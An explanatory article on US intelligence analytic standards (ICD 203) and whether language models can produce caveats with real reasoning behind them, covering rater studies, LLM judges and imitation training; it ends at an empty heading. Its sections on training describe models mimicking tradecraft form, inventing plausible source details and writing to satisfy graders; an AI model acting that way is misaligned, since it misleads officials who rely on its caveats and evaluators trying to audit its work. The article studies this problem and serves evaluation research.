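# Boilerplate caveats and imitated tradecraft in AI intelligence analysis

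## What do the analytic standards require, and what is compliance in form only?

Intelligence analysts turn reports from informants, satellite images, intercepted messages and public sources into written judgements for decision makers. In the United States, they follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues for all the country's intelligence agencies. They must describe their sources, state how uncertain they are, separate evidence from opinion and consider other explanations. The finished report, called an analytic product, therefore has a recognisable form. It uses probability words from a fixed list and usually includes a statement of confidence, a note on the sources and a passage on alternatives.

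A language model can produce text that looks as if it meets the analytic standards. It is hard to tell whether the model also did the reasoning that the text is supposed to record, because the reader usually has only the finished text. Researchers have published few direct tests of AI systems on intelligence products. Most of the relevant evidence comes from human analysts, who have had the same problem for decades, and from general research on language models.

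### Where the directive came from

ICD 203 goes back to the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the agencies that wrongly judged that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Inquiries followed both, and in December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which provides for reviews of finished intelligence products. Under the section now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers should check, among other things, whether products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

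The Iraq estimate that prompted the reform already included confidence levels but did not explain what they meant. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (NIU) pointed this out in a 2019 paper, released in 2024.

ODNI first issued the directive, ICD 203, in June 2007 and replaced it in January 2015 with the version now in force, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Two technical amendments have followed. One, from late 2022, gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The other requires agency heads to give analysts yearly training in the standards. It probably took effect in June 2023, when the Director approved the standards again, according to ODNI's public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*. Neither amendment changed the nine tradecraft standards or the table of probability words. ODNI's *Intelligence Community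 Directives* page still lists ICD 203, with a notice that the agencies' policies are under review, so the directive may change again.

Compliance also affects analysts' careers. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, the December 2022 law that required yearly training told the agencies' heads of analysis to report how compliance with ICD 203 figures in analysts' evaluations, bonuses and promotions. Human analysts therefore already work under something like a reward for visible compliance.

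### The nine standards

The directive opens with four general demands: analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. A fifth demand is that it follow nine analytic tradecraft standards, "tradecraft" being the profession's word for its working methods. In brief, analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
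2. express and explain the uncertainty of major judgements;
3. distinguish intelligence information from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how judgements have changed or stayed the same;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where it helps.

Most of the caveats in a product come from the first four standards. Standard 1 requires analysts to identify the sources behind a judgement and describe whatever affects their credibility, such as the age of the information, the source's access and motives, or the chance of deception. (A companion directive, ICD 206, contains the detailed sourcing rules.) Standard 2 requires analysts to name the causes of uncertainty and explain how these affect the analysis, including how far a judgement depends on an assumption.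 Where appropriate, they also name indicators, which are observable events that would raise or lower the uncertainty.

Standard 3 requires analysts to distinguish what a source reported from their own interpretation of it. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain how the judgement would be affected if it proved wrong. Standard 4 requires them to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially where uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have serious effects.

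The analyst has to connect each caveat to the judgement. Standard 2 requires analysts to explain what information is missing and what difference it makes, so a stock phrase saying that information is incomplete does not meet it. ODNI warns against "boilerplate language" by name only under standard 7, which requires analysts to explain why a judgement has changed or stayed the same. Under standard 8, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to lower the risk of being wrong. A product so heavily qualified that no event could contradict it would therefore fail standard 8, however many uncertainties it listed.

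Every product must "implement and exhibit" these standards, in the directive's phrase. An analyst implements the standard on alternatives by weighing them, and exhibits it by showing the reader that weighing. Exhibiting matters because an official reading the report may be unable to question the analyst and needs the reasoning on the page. An analyst who thought hard but didn't show the reasoning has therefore fallen short. But a reviewer who has only the product can see only what it exhibits, and has to infer whether the analyst did the weighing.

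### Likelihood and confidence

For statements of probability, analysts must use one of two sets of words, each tied to a percentage range:

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
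| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and analysts who do must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. That disclaimer will read alike in every product, which is fine because it defines terms. The same is true of the "What We Mean When We Say" text box that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates, has put in its products. Repeated wording is a fault when it replaces an account of the particular evidence.

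The percentages measure likelihood, which is how probable an event is. Confidence is how well founded the judgement is, and depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. They might also put the chance of a coup at 50 per cent, but with hardly any confidence, if they have no sources in the country. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two.

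Likelihood and confidence are distinct but not independent. The NIU researchers illustrated this with two forecasts about the imaginary states of Sylvania and Freedonia. An analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade tomorrow and attach moderate confidence. But attaching low confidence to a forecast that Sylvania will almost certainly invade tomorrow is nonsensical, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. An analyst can follow the rule of stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences and still produce the second forecast.

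ODNI lists what analysts may base confidence levels on but sets no criteria for "high", "moderate" or "low", and the NIU researchers found that agencies differed over what should count. They also described what appeared to be a default to "moderate" for most products, though this is an impression from inside the profession and no count supports it. If it is right, human analysts were already using a label that complied in form but gave the reader almost no information, well before any language model drafted a report.

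### The same judgement with two sets of caveats

Surface compliance, or tradecraft mimicry, means showing the visible marks of a standard without doing the reasoning the standard calls for. An invented case makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that satellite images show fuel trucks gathering at the base of a missile brigade, and that an informant reports an order to deploy. An analyst might write:

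> The brigade will probably deploy to the northern border within two weeks. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Our information is incomplete, and our sources vary in reliability. Other explanations are possible, and the situation could change quickly.

Or the analyst might write:

> The brigade will probably deploy to the northern border within two weeks. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. The report of a deployment order comes from an informant who heard it second-hand and whose last two reports on the brigade were wrong. Without that report, we would put the chance of deployment at about even, since the fuel trucks fit an exercise equally well. If the brigade leaves its reload missiles in storage, an exercise becomes the more likely explanation.

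Both versions make the same forecast, so they will be right or wrong together. Both take their probability word from the table and state confidence in a separate sentence. They also both mention sources, uncertainty and alternatives, so a reviewer using a checklist of features could tick the same boxes for each.

The caveats in the first version are boilerplate because they would read the same whatever the evidence, even in a report on a wheat harvest or a central bank. Those in the second version are specific to this brigade and this informant. If the informant confesses the next morning to having invented the order, an official with the second version knows to lower the estimate to about even, while an official with only the first can't tell from it that the informant mattered.

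The second version also shows where the estimate came from, so a sceptical colleague can challenge it. They could reasonably object that a second-hand source with two recent failures should not move an estimate from "roughly even" to "probably", or that "moderate" confidence is too generous. Good tradecraft makes this kind of correction possible, though it does not guarantee a good judgement.

Specific detail is only a sign of substance, however, and a writer can imitate it too. The claim that the estimate would be roughly even without the informant is true only if whoever made the estimate would have judged the odds that way. A writer could settle on "probably" for some other reason and then invent the claim, and readers couldn't tell from the text. To check it, someone would have to remove the informant's report and ask for the estimate again.

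### Why the question arises for language models

A tired analyst can write the first version by pasting in last week's caveats, and a language model can learn to write it during training, which usually has three stages. Developers first train the model to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. They then train it to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, people, another model or an automatic check score the model's own answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

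Any of these stages can teach a model to write "moderate confidence" in the right place. They may also teach it to connect thin evidence with a cautious estimate, since careful analysts' reports contain that connection as well as the phrases. A model can write a fluent source note whether or not it has learned the connection.

The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, who might use such systems, want to know how anyone can verify a model's compliance with ICD 203 on objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. They pose the question as a research topic on an undated Air University page, *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They have in mind systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model. They regard the ability to summarise everything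 the agencies know on a topic as too powerful to ignore, but they worry that models fabricate sources and give different answers to identical inputs. Those faults are serious but cruder than surface compliance, because a summary could cite only real documents, come out the same every time, and still carry the first version's caveats.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, asked whether AI can meet the standards. McMahon chose standards 3 and 4 because they seemed easiest to test with a simple tool, and worked out what an AI system would have to do to satisfy them. The main example is a surveillance report on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. The system should report those facts in the source's own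 terms, with a citation, before it says that the suspect was driving "evasively". It should support that interpretation by citing something that defines or illustrates counter-surveillance behaviour. When it presents an alternative explanation, it should be able to explain why the alternative was less persuasive and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis.

A reader can check several of McMahon's requirements on the page, such as citations, exact quotation and adherence to a set format. McMahon also expects the system to revise its findings if, for example, a later surveillance report establishes that someone other than the suspect was driving. No one can confirm this from a single output, however well organised, so checking it requires a second run with the new report added. McMahon thought that AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards" and recommended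 an experiment, but the paper reports no results from one.

McMahon also proposed a new paragraph for ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain the reasoning and evidence behind it. ODNI has since adopted a similar principle in a separate directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI, and agencies must design and deploy their AI systems so that staff can adhere to ICD 203. The systems must also be auditable for compliance with relevant guidance. The directive's policy section does not specify how an auditor would establish that a system's caveats reflect any weighing of the evidence, so the 55th Wing's question has no official answer.

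## Can evaluators and readers tell form from substance on the page?

The agencies already grade finished products against ICD 203, and one that wanted to check a model's reports would probably start the same way. ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group, which monitors compliance, wrote a *Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards* for this grading. ODNI doesn't appear to have published the scale, but Tim van Gelder, a member of a University of Melbourne project that has used it, describes it on his blog.

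The scale is 26 pages long, with about two pages for each standard. Raters score eight of the nine standards as "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent", worth zero to three points, and explain their choice in comments. They rate the remaining standard, on accurate judgements, as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". Two raters agree on an evaluation of each product, and a third checks it.

Rating the substance of a product takes a lot of work. A rater can check in a few seconds that a passage on alternatives exists, but to grade the analysis, the rater has to work out which alternatives were plausible, what each one assumes and what would follow from it, and then see whether the product dealt with them. Van Gelder thought this can be as large a task as writing the product.

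### How far human raters agree

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman describe *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018) as the first empirical study of the ICD 203 criteria. They gave postgraduate students in London a simplified version of the scale and asked them to rate short reports on invented intelligence problems. Each problem contained all the information needed to solve it. In the first experiment, 41 students read the scale for about half an hour and then rated 27 reports. In the second, 36 other students practised on a sample report in small groups for 45 minutes and then rated 13 of the same reports. Agreement rose from 0.29 in the first experiment to 0.61 in the second.

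These figures are intraclass correlations. Suppose that each score is the sum of two parts: the quality of the report, as raters see it on average, and an error that varies from rater to rater. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports:

> ICC = variance between reports ÷ (variance between reports + variance of the errors)

If raters differ only because they read different reports, the figure is 1. If the scores depend entirely on who did the rating, it is 0. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor and anything from 0.60 is good. Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors, so the average of *k* raters is more reliable than any one of them:

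> ICC of the average = *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

The 0.29 and 0.61 are for the average of three raters, and both are very imprecise. Their 95 per cent intervals run from −0.33 to 0.65 and from −0.10 to 0.89, so they overlap heavily and each includes zero. The researchers had also picked the 13 reports for the second experiment because raters agreed least about them in the first, so some improvement was likely even if the practice had taught the students nothing.

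A larger study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays, trained them for two hours and had each rate the same 64 reports. Agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Putting 0.37 into the formula gives 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, so the gain is about what averaging alone would produce. ODNI's use of three raters looks sensible on this evidence, although its raters discuss a product rather than simply averaging their scores.

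The raters in both studies were new to the scale and were rating answers to self-contained puzzles. Experienced reviewers might agree more often, but real products are harder to judge, and the researchers did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

Agreement also doesn't show that raters have judged the substance, since raters who only counted headings would agree perfectly. In the 2018 study, the students who had practised agreed more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but they still disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and logic. Practice may have taught them which visible features to look for, since a passage on alternatives is easier to find than a flaw in an argument. It may equally have taught them what those criteria meant.

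The best evidence that the scale measures some substance is a comparison with experts. Marcoci and colleagues also had ratings of the same reports from project members who had studied the problems closely and did not use the scale. The students' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.29 without practice and 0.61 with it. Because the problems had agreed solutions, the experts could rely on more than a general impression. But if the better-reasoned reports were also better organised, a student who looked only at organisation would also have matched the experts to some extent.

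### "Box-ticking"

In a three-hour discussion after the 2019 study, one of the raters' main complaints was that the scale encouraged "box-ticking". They had to give marks if a feature was present, whatever its quality. One rater felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that scored highly for its clear message even though it did not address the question.

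A third complaint, according to one rater, was that a report could earn a "fair" if it stated a probability without explaining it, while a report that gave a wrong explanation lost marks. In the missile brigade example, a rater could fault the analyst who admits that a second-hand report moved the estimate from even to "probably", but would have nothing to fault in the statement that "our sources vary in reliability". A writer who learned from such marks would keep caveats vague, and so might a model if a developer used the marks as a training reward.

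Fourteen raters answered a question about whether the scale helped them separate the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing. Eight found it fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two slightly useful.

Marcoci and colleagues also correlated each criterion with the rest of the scale, and found 0.53 for logical argument, 0.46 for uncertainty, but only 0.19 for accurate judgements. The three levels of the accurate judgements item concern how clearly and firmly a report states its conclusions, so the low correlation shows only that raters' marks for this had little to do with their other marks. It doesn't show that reports with good tradecraft were no more accurate than the others, because the calculation did not compare the reports' conclusions with the right answers.

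Van Gelder, whose project ran both studies, thought a tired or bored rater might end up grading the appearance of adherence. He suggested a "one minus" method, in which a product starts with full marks and loses points for each specific problem. A competent rater could then go straight to the faults without checking every strength, and a product would gain no points for an extra heading.

He raised a related problem with adding up the marks, which was that a product could contain "howling errors of logic" and still get a high total from everything else. His colleague Mark Burgman had argued for replacing the sum with a rule. For example, a product might count as excellent only if its logic was excellent and everything else was at least good.

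Deducting points works best on text that makes definite claims. The boilerplate version of the brigade report contains no false statement or faulty inference, so a rater looking for errors might give it nearly full marks. To mark it down, the rater would have to count a missing explanation as a fault, and may need to have seen the informant's record to know that one is missing. Van Gelder proposed the method but reported no trial of it.

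### Does good process lead to accurate judgements?

Even a rater who could always tell substance from form would be grading a report's reasoning, and the quality of that reasoning may not predict whether the report is right. In a 2011 passage that Marcoci and colleagues quote, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers raised this objection. They wrote that the intelligence community had "tacitly placed a massive institutional bet" on its own theory that analysts who conform better to the process standards will be more accurate.

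Marcoci and colleagues identified three assumptions behind ICD 203: that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. Their experiments dealt with the first two. They acknowledged that the third was untested, and could cite only thin evidence about related methods. Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for working through a problem. He found that researchers had studied six, that three had credible studies behind them, and that only one had worked consistently in experiments.

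Defenders of process standards reasonably answer that one outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. An official may also need the reasoning to challenge or update it, even if the hit rate stays the same. But without a record of outcomes, agencies have no independent way to check the scale, which, as van Gelder pointed out, is the best measure they have only because it is the only one.

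Practitioners have given similar warnings. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warned analysts and managers against letting tradecraft become "a performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Another Cipher Brief contributor, who interviews intelligence officers for research, found that they saw value in ticking the boxes on an ICD 203 checklist, but that few treated routine self-examination as vital. A former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, who now teaches intelligence writing, wrote in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that students soon learn that "the challenge is not the template, it's the discipline".

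Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, partly blames software. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, a September 2026 essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears at first as an obvious error. These are the opinions of experienced people, none of whom measured how common the problem is.

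### Language models as judges

An agency that uses AI to write reports will be tempted to use it to grade them too. LLM judges are inexpensive and might avoid the box-ticking that fatigue causes in human raters. Researchers have tested such judges mostly on legal exams, scientific papers and job interviews, so the results apply to intelligence products only by analogy.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on Poland's qualifying exam for the chamber that hears public contract disputes. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

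| Judgment by | Use of law, committee (of 30) | Use of law, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee found references to provisions that did not exist and to others that did not apply. GPT-4o largely missed these faults. Karp and colleagues concluded that it had overvalued style and length, but their scores fit that explanation poorly. The judgment by Bielik, a small Polish model, lacked a complete header and signatures, and the committee found it too terse to understand. If GPT-4o had been rewarding style and length, it should have scored this judgment far below the other two, yet it gave it 85. GPT-4o may have scored anything that resembled a judgment generously. Three texts scored by one model are too few to show which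 explanation is right.

The committee of human experts also had the impression at first glance that the judgments were legally valid, and found the faults only on closer reading. An official who skims a report between meetings may never notice such faults.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges can do better. *GPBam*, a benchmark of German law exams from November 2026, cites comparisons with expert marking in which carefully specified judges gave useful assessments. As safeguards, *GPBam* uses judges from three developers, gives each a reference solution and takes the median score. It also instructs them to credit departures from that solution only if they are legally sound. An intelligence agency could copy most of these safeguards, but it would have no reference solution for a question about next month's troop movements.

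An LLM judge can notice a gap in substance and still disagree with an expert about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because the candidate had not mentioned the provision that decided the case. Claude 4.6 Opus pointed out the same omission but gave the answer 5.5. The examiner who gave it 7 thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning.

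This is the distinction ICD 203 draws between implementing a standard and exhibiting it. The generous examiner credited reasoning that the candidate had probably done, and the harsh one wanted that reasoning on the page. It is only one answer, but the examiners' scores of 1, 7 and 8 make it hard to miss that the criterion was ambiguous. Close agreement between LLM judges can mislead by hiding such ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a model applying an ambiguous criterion has to settle on one interpretation of it. If several models settle on the same one, their scores will agree and nobody will notice the ambiguity.

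The closest parallel to an intelligence product is the report that a company's security analysts write about a suspected cyberattack. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist for such reports from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. The checklist covers much more than format, including whether the report states its assumptions and how well it uses local knowledge, such as what the affected machine is for. An LLM judge using the checklist gave ratings closer to those of veteran practitioners than two earlier methods did.

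That is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn ICD 203 into instructions for a judge. But the checklist gives credit for a clear and persuasive conclusion, which a fluent but empty report could provide. Matching veterans on ordinary reports is also easier than catching a report that a model wrote to satisfy the checklist.

### How judges treat hedges

ICD 203 requires analysts to express uncertainty, so it matters how LLM judges score hedged answers. The evidence so far suggests that they tend to mark them down. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers containing epistemic markers, which are phrases such as "I'm certain that" or "it might be". All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with markers, especially when the markers expressed uncertainty.

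Later experiments found a similar preference in more realistic settings. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had several models score hedged and confident versions of the same interview answers, with each version scored 20 times on a five-point rubric. The models more often rejected the hedging candidates or advanced them with reservations. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reworded scientific papers while preserving their content. LLM reviewers preferred the versions in high-confidence language, often by enough to change the decision to accept or reject.

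LLM judges may be right to treat a hedge as evidence about the quality of an answer, because people who hedge often do know less. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that this kind of defence fails for some other surface markers, including signs of authority and of popularity. The researchers added the markers to answers without changing the body of each answer, and the LLM judges' scores shifted. Three computer science graduates then compared 250 pairs for each of four kinds of marker and rated the marked and unmarked answers as equivalent.

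It applies more strongly to hedges, because a hedge can change what a sentence claims. "The brigade will deploy" and "the brigade will probably deploy" are different forecasts, and if the evidence is strong, the second is too cautious. The right mark for a hedge therefore depends on the evidence, and a judge that penalises hedges without considering it makes the same mistake as a writer who adds them that way.

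An agency that used a general-purpose judge could therefore favour overconfident reports. If it added a rubric with a criterion for stating uncertainty, the judge might instead favour reports with a caveat in every paragraph. None of these experiments used a rubric based on ICD 203, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. A judge could also make both errors when scoring a single report, giving credit for a boilerplate paragraph on uncertainty while preferring the boldest wording in the key judgements.

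### What readers trust, and how well they do

The ICD 203 standards exist partly to earn the trust of the officials who read the finished analysis. One study tested whether AI systems that follow the standards earn more trust and whether their users do better work. It used the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which scores a system from zero to three on each of nine criteria. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) adapted these criteria from the nine standards in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*. To score well on distinguishing evidence from judgement, for instance, a summarising tool might state how many reports it drew on, link to them and come with documents that set out its assumptions.

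In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) built two tools, each in a high-scoring and a low-scoring version. The first, Facewise, helped airport security officers decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Both versions used the same algorithm, but the high-scoring one also displayed its confidence as a percentage and offered details of its method and training data. The researchers analysed results from 146 officers, half using each version.

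The second tool, READIT, is closer to intelligence work. It summarised and grouped documents for 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security. The analysts had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. The high-scoring version of the tool included the original documents and a chart of topics. Four researchers compared each analyst's report with the known answer.

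| Average result | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' MAST rating (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, general questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | report score 2.82 | report score 3.33 |

Trust was higher for the high-scoring versions on some measures. The security officers trusted the high-scoring version of Facewise more on the general questionnaire, though a second questionnaire showed no significant difference. They also thought it less risky and more beneficial. The intelligence analysts showed no statistically significant difference on the general questionnaire, but they rated the high-scoring version of READIT higher on credibility and on a group of questions about the system's purpose.

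Neither tool changed performance significantly. The officers with the high-scoring Facewise were right slightly more often, though chance could explain the difference, and took about two seconds longer per pair. The analysts with the high-scoring READIT wrote slightly worse reports on average. The two groups had only 11 and 12 people, so that difference is very weak evidence, and the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

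Salehi and colleagues tested useful information, such as links to documents and confidence figures, so their result doesn't show how readers respond to empty caveats. They also did not check whether people trusted the tools more when the tools were right. But an agency that picked the versions users said they trusted most would have had no evidence that those versions led to better decisions. If real information can raise trust without changing performance, it would be risky to treat a reader's trust as a sign that the caveats have substance.

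Readers can also trust a product because of features unrelated to its caveats, such as its visuals. The May 2026 article in The Cipher Brief notes that the rules for formatting endnotes are almost as detailed as a publisher's style manual but include little guidance on keeping visual and digital media objective. High-quality visuals can therefore suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, even when the text beside them is properly hedged.

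### The case for fixed forms

Templates are still worth keeping, because a required heading reminds a busy analyst to ask a question they might have skipped. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* urges US Army intelligence to adopt the tradecraft standards as a check on cognitive bias, an inherent weakness of intuition. Even an analyst who fills in "Alternatives" only because the template requires it may realize while writing that the fuel trucks fit an exercise just as well as a deployment.

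Fixed forms help readers too. An official who reads dozens of products a week knows where to look for the sources and the confidence level, and can compare this week's report with last week's. Omissions are also easier to see, so a reviewer who knows nothing about the subject can still send a product back if it has no passage on alternatives.

Machines can do that kind of checking well. In the Polish study, Karp and colleagues also had models answer yes-or-no questions about the formal requirements in 101 cases, such as whether a party had received the required notice. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers and the examiners considered this use safe as long as a lawyer reviewed the results. An agency could likewise use software to check that a product cites its sources and uses the approved probability words, which would give human reviewers more time to assess the argument.

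The benefits depend partly on whether a person or a model fills in the form. When a human analyst leaves the alternatives passage blank or writes one weak sentence, a reviewer can see that the analyst may not have done the work. A language model will write fluent text under every heading whether or not there is anything to put there, so a complete form is weaker evidence about a model's report than about a person's. The heading also can't prompt a model to think unless the model considers the alternatives before reaching its judgement and lets them affect it.

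Agencies could ask for entries that are harder to fill with stock phrases. They might replace the "Source reliability" field with "Which source, if withdrawn, would change the estimate most, and what would the estimate become?" The boilerplate about sources of varying reliability would not answer that question, and a reviewer could see this at a glance. A model could still invent a specific answer, and a reviewer could detect that only by running the analysis again without the source.

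## How would a model learn the form without the substance?

A developer who wanted a model to write like an intelligence analyst would probably start by training it to reproduce finished reports. The analysts who wrote those reports had read the source files, but the model often gets only the reports. A declassified assessment, for instance, may contain a warning that the sourcing is thin but not the sources the analyst was judging.

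### Imitating caveats without seeing the evidence

In imitation training, a model receives some text, the prompt, and learns how often each possible continuation follows text like it. If the prompt omits the evidence, the model can do no better than average over the evidence that analysts might have had:

> p(caveat | prompt) = Σ p(caveat | evidence) × p(evidence | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every state the evidence could be in.

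Suppose sourcing is weak in 30 per cent of cases and sound in the other 70 per cent, and analysts attach a caveat to all of the weak cases and 20 per cent of the sound ones. The formula gives 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. Since the model can't tell the cases apart, it attaches a caveat to 44 per cent of each kind.

| | Analysts | Model without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat rate, weak sourcing | 100% | 44% |
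| Caveat rate, sound sourcing | 20% | 44% |
| Caveat rate, all reports | 44% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio of a caveat | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that sourcing is weak, given a caveat | 68% | 30% |

The likelihood ratio is the caveat rate for weak sourcing divided by the rate for sound sourcing. For the analyst's caveats it is about 5, so an official who sees one should raise their estimate of the chance of weak sourcing from 30 to 68 per cent. The official's estimate should stay at 30 per cent after a caveat from the model, whose ratio is 1. An auditor who counted caveats would find the same number in both sets of reports.

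Imitation produces worse results with specific caveats than with vague ones. In the missile brigade example, the better report mentioned an informant whose last two reports were wrong. A model trained to write such sentences without seeing the informant's file learns that reports contain such details, and it will make up a plausible one. Training it on better-written reports could therefore make its inventions more convincing.

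The calculation assumes that the model matches the frequencies in its training data exactly, and that the software picks continuations in proportion to their probability. If the software always took the more likely option, this model would never add a caveat, because 44 per cent is less than half. The calculation also assumes that the prompt contains no clue about the sourcing, which is less realistic, since a question about a closed country is itself a clue that sources will be few. Suppose the prompt does contain a clue to whether the sourcing is weak or sound, and the clue is right four times in five. Applying the formula to each value of the clue gives caveats in 62 per cent of weak cases and 36 per cent of sound ones, which brings the likelihood ratio back up only to 1.7.

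If the developer puts the source files in the prompt, the model no longer has to average over the evidence that might be present, because it can see which evidence is. It then imitates the analysts best by attaching a caveat to all the weak cases and a fifth of the sound ones, so a caveat is again five times as likely in a weak case as in a sound one. A developer could achieve this by pairing each report with its source files during training. Retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies documents only when an analyst uses the system, may not be enough if the model learned its caveats from reports alone.

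### What the imitation experiments found

An early experiment produced the same split between form and substance in ordinary chatbots. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on roughly 100,000 of ChatGPT's outputs. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

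On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators did no better than they had before the imitation training, and sometimes did worse. When asked a technical question about machine learning, one imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. In the formula's terms, ChatGPT's knowledge was the hidden evidence, because the imitators' training text contained ChatGPT's answers but very little of the knowledge behind them.

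Gudibande and colleagues also found a case where imitation worked. They trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one of the tests, and its accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger model also helped. So imitation can pass on substance if the examples cover the task closely enough. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was far weaker than today's leading systems. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the gap between form and substance arises than of how large it is now.

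In the same month, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). On this view, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text. Alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which format to use with people. A small set of examples should then be enough for alignment, so the researchers assembled 1,000 prompts on varied subjects with answers in one consistent style.

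The hypothesis implies that a model can learn the look of an analytic product from very little data, perhaps a thousand reports. It also implies that the model need not learn to weigh evidence from those reports, because it may already have learned to do so from other text. Whether its caveats had substance would then depend on whether the model used that ability when writing in the new format.

Later researchers have narrowed the hypothesis more than they have confirmed or overturned it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the supporting experiments mainly tested chat, where a model needs mostly cosmetic changes, and didn't show how models improve at reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that much, but not all, of what alignment adds is superficial, especially in training for safety and against toxic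 language. That is a little worrying for caveats, since models learn many of their stock warnings in safety training.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traced part of the dispute over this hypothesis to loose terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Some supporters had shown that a model can adapt from few examples, others that it can adapt with changes to few of its parameters, and others that a good prompt is enough. These may be different claims, and none of them settles whether a model that has adopted a format also does the work that the format implies.

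### Rewarding what a grader can see

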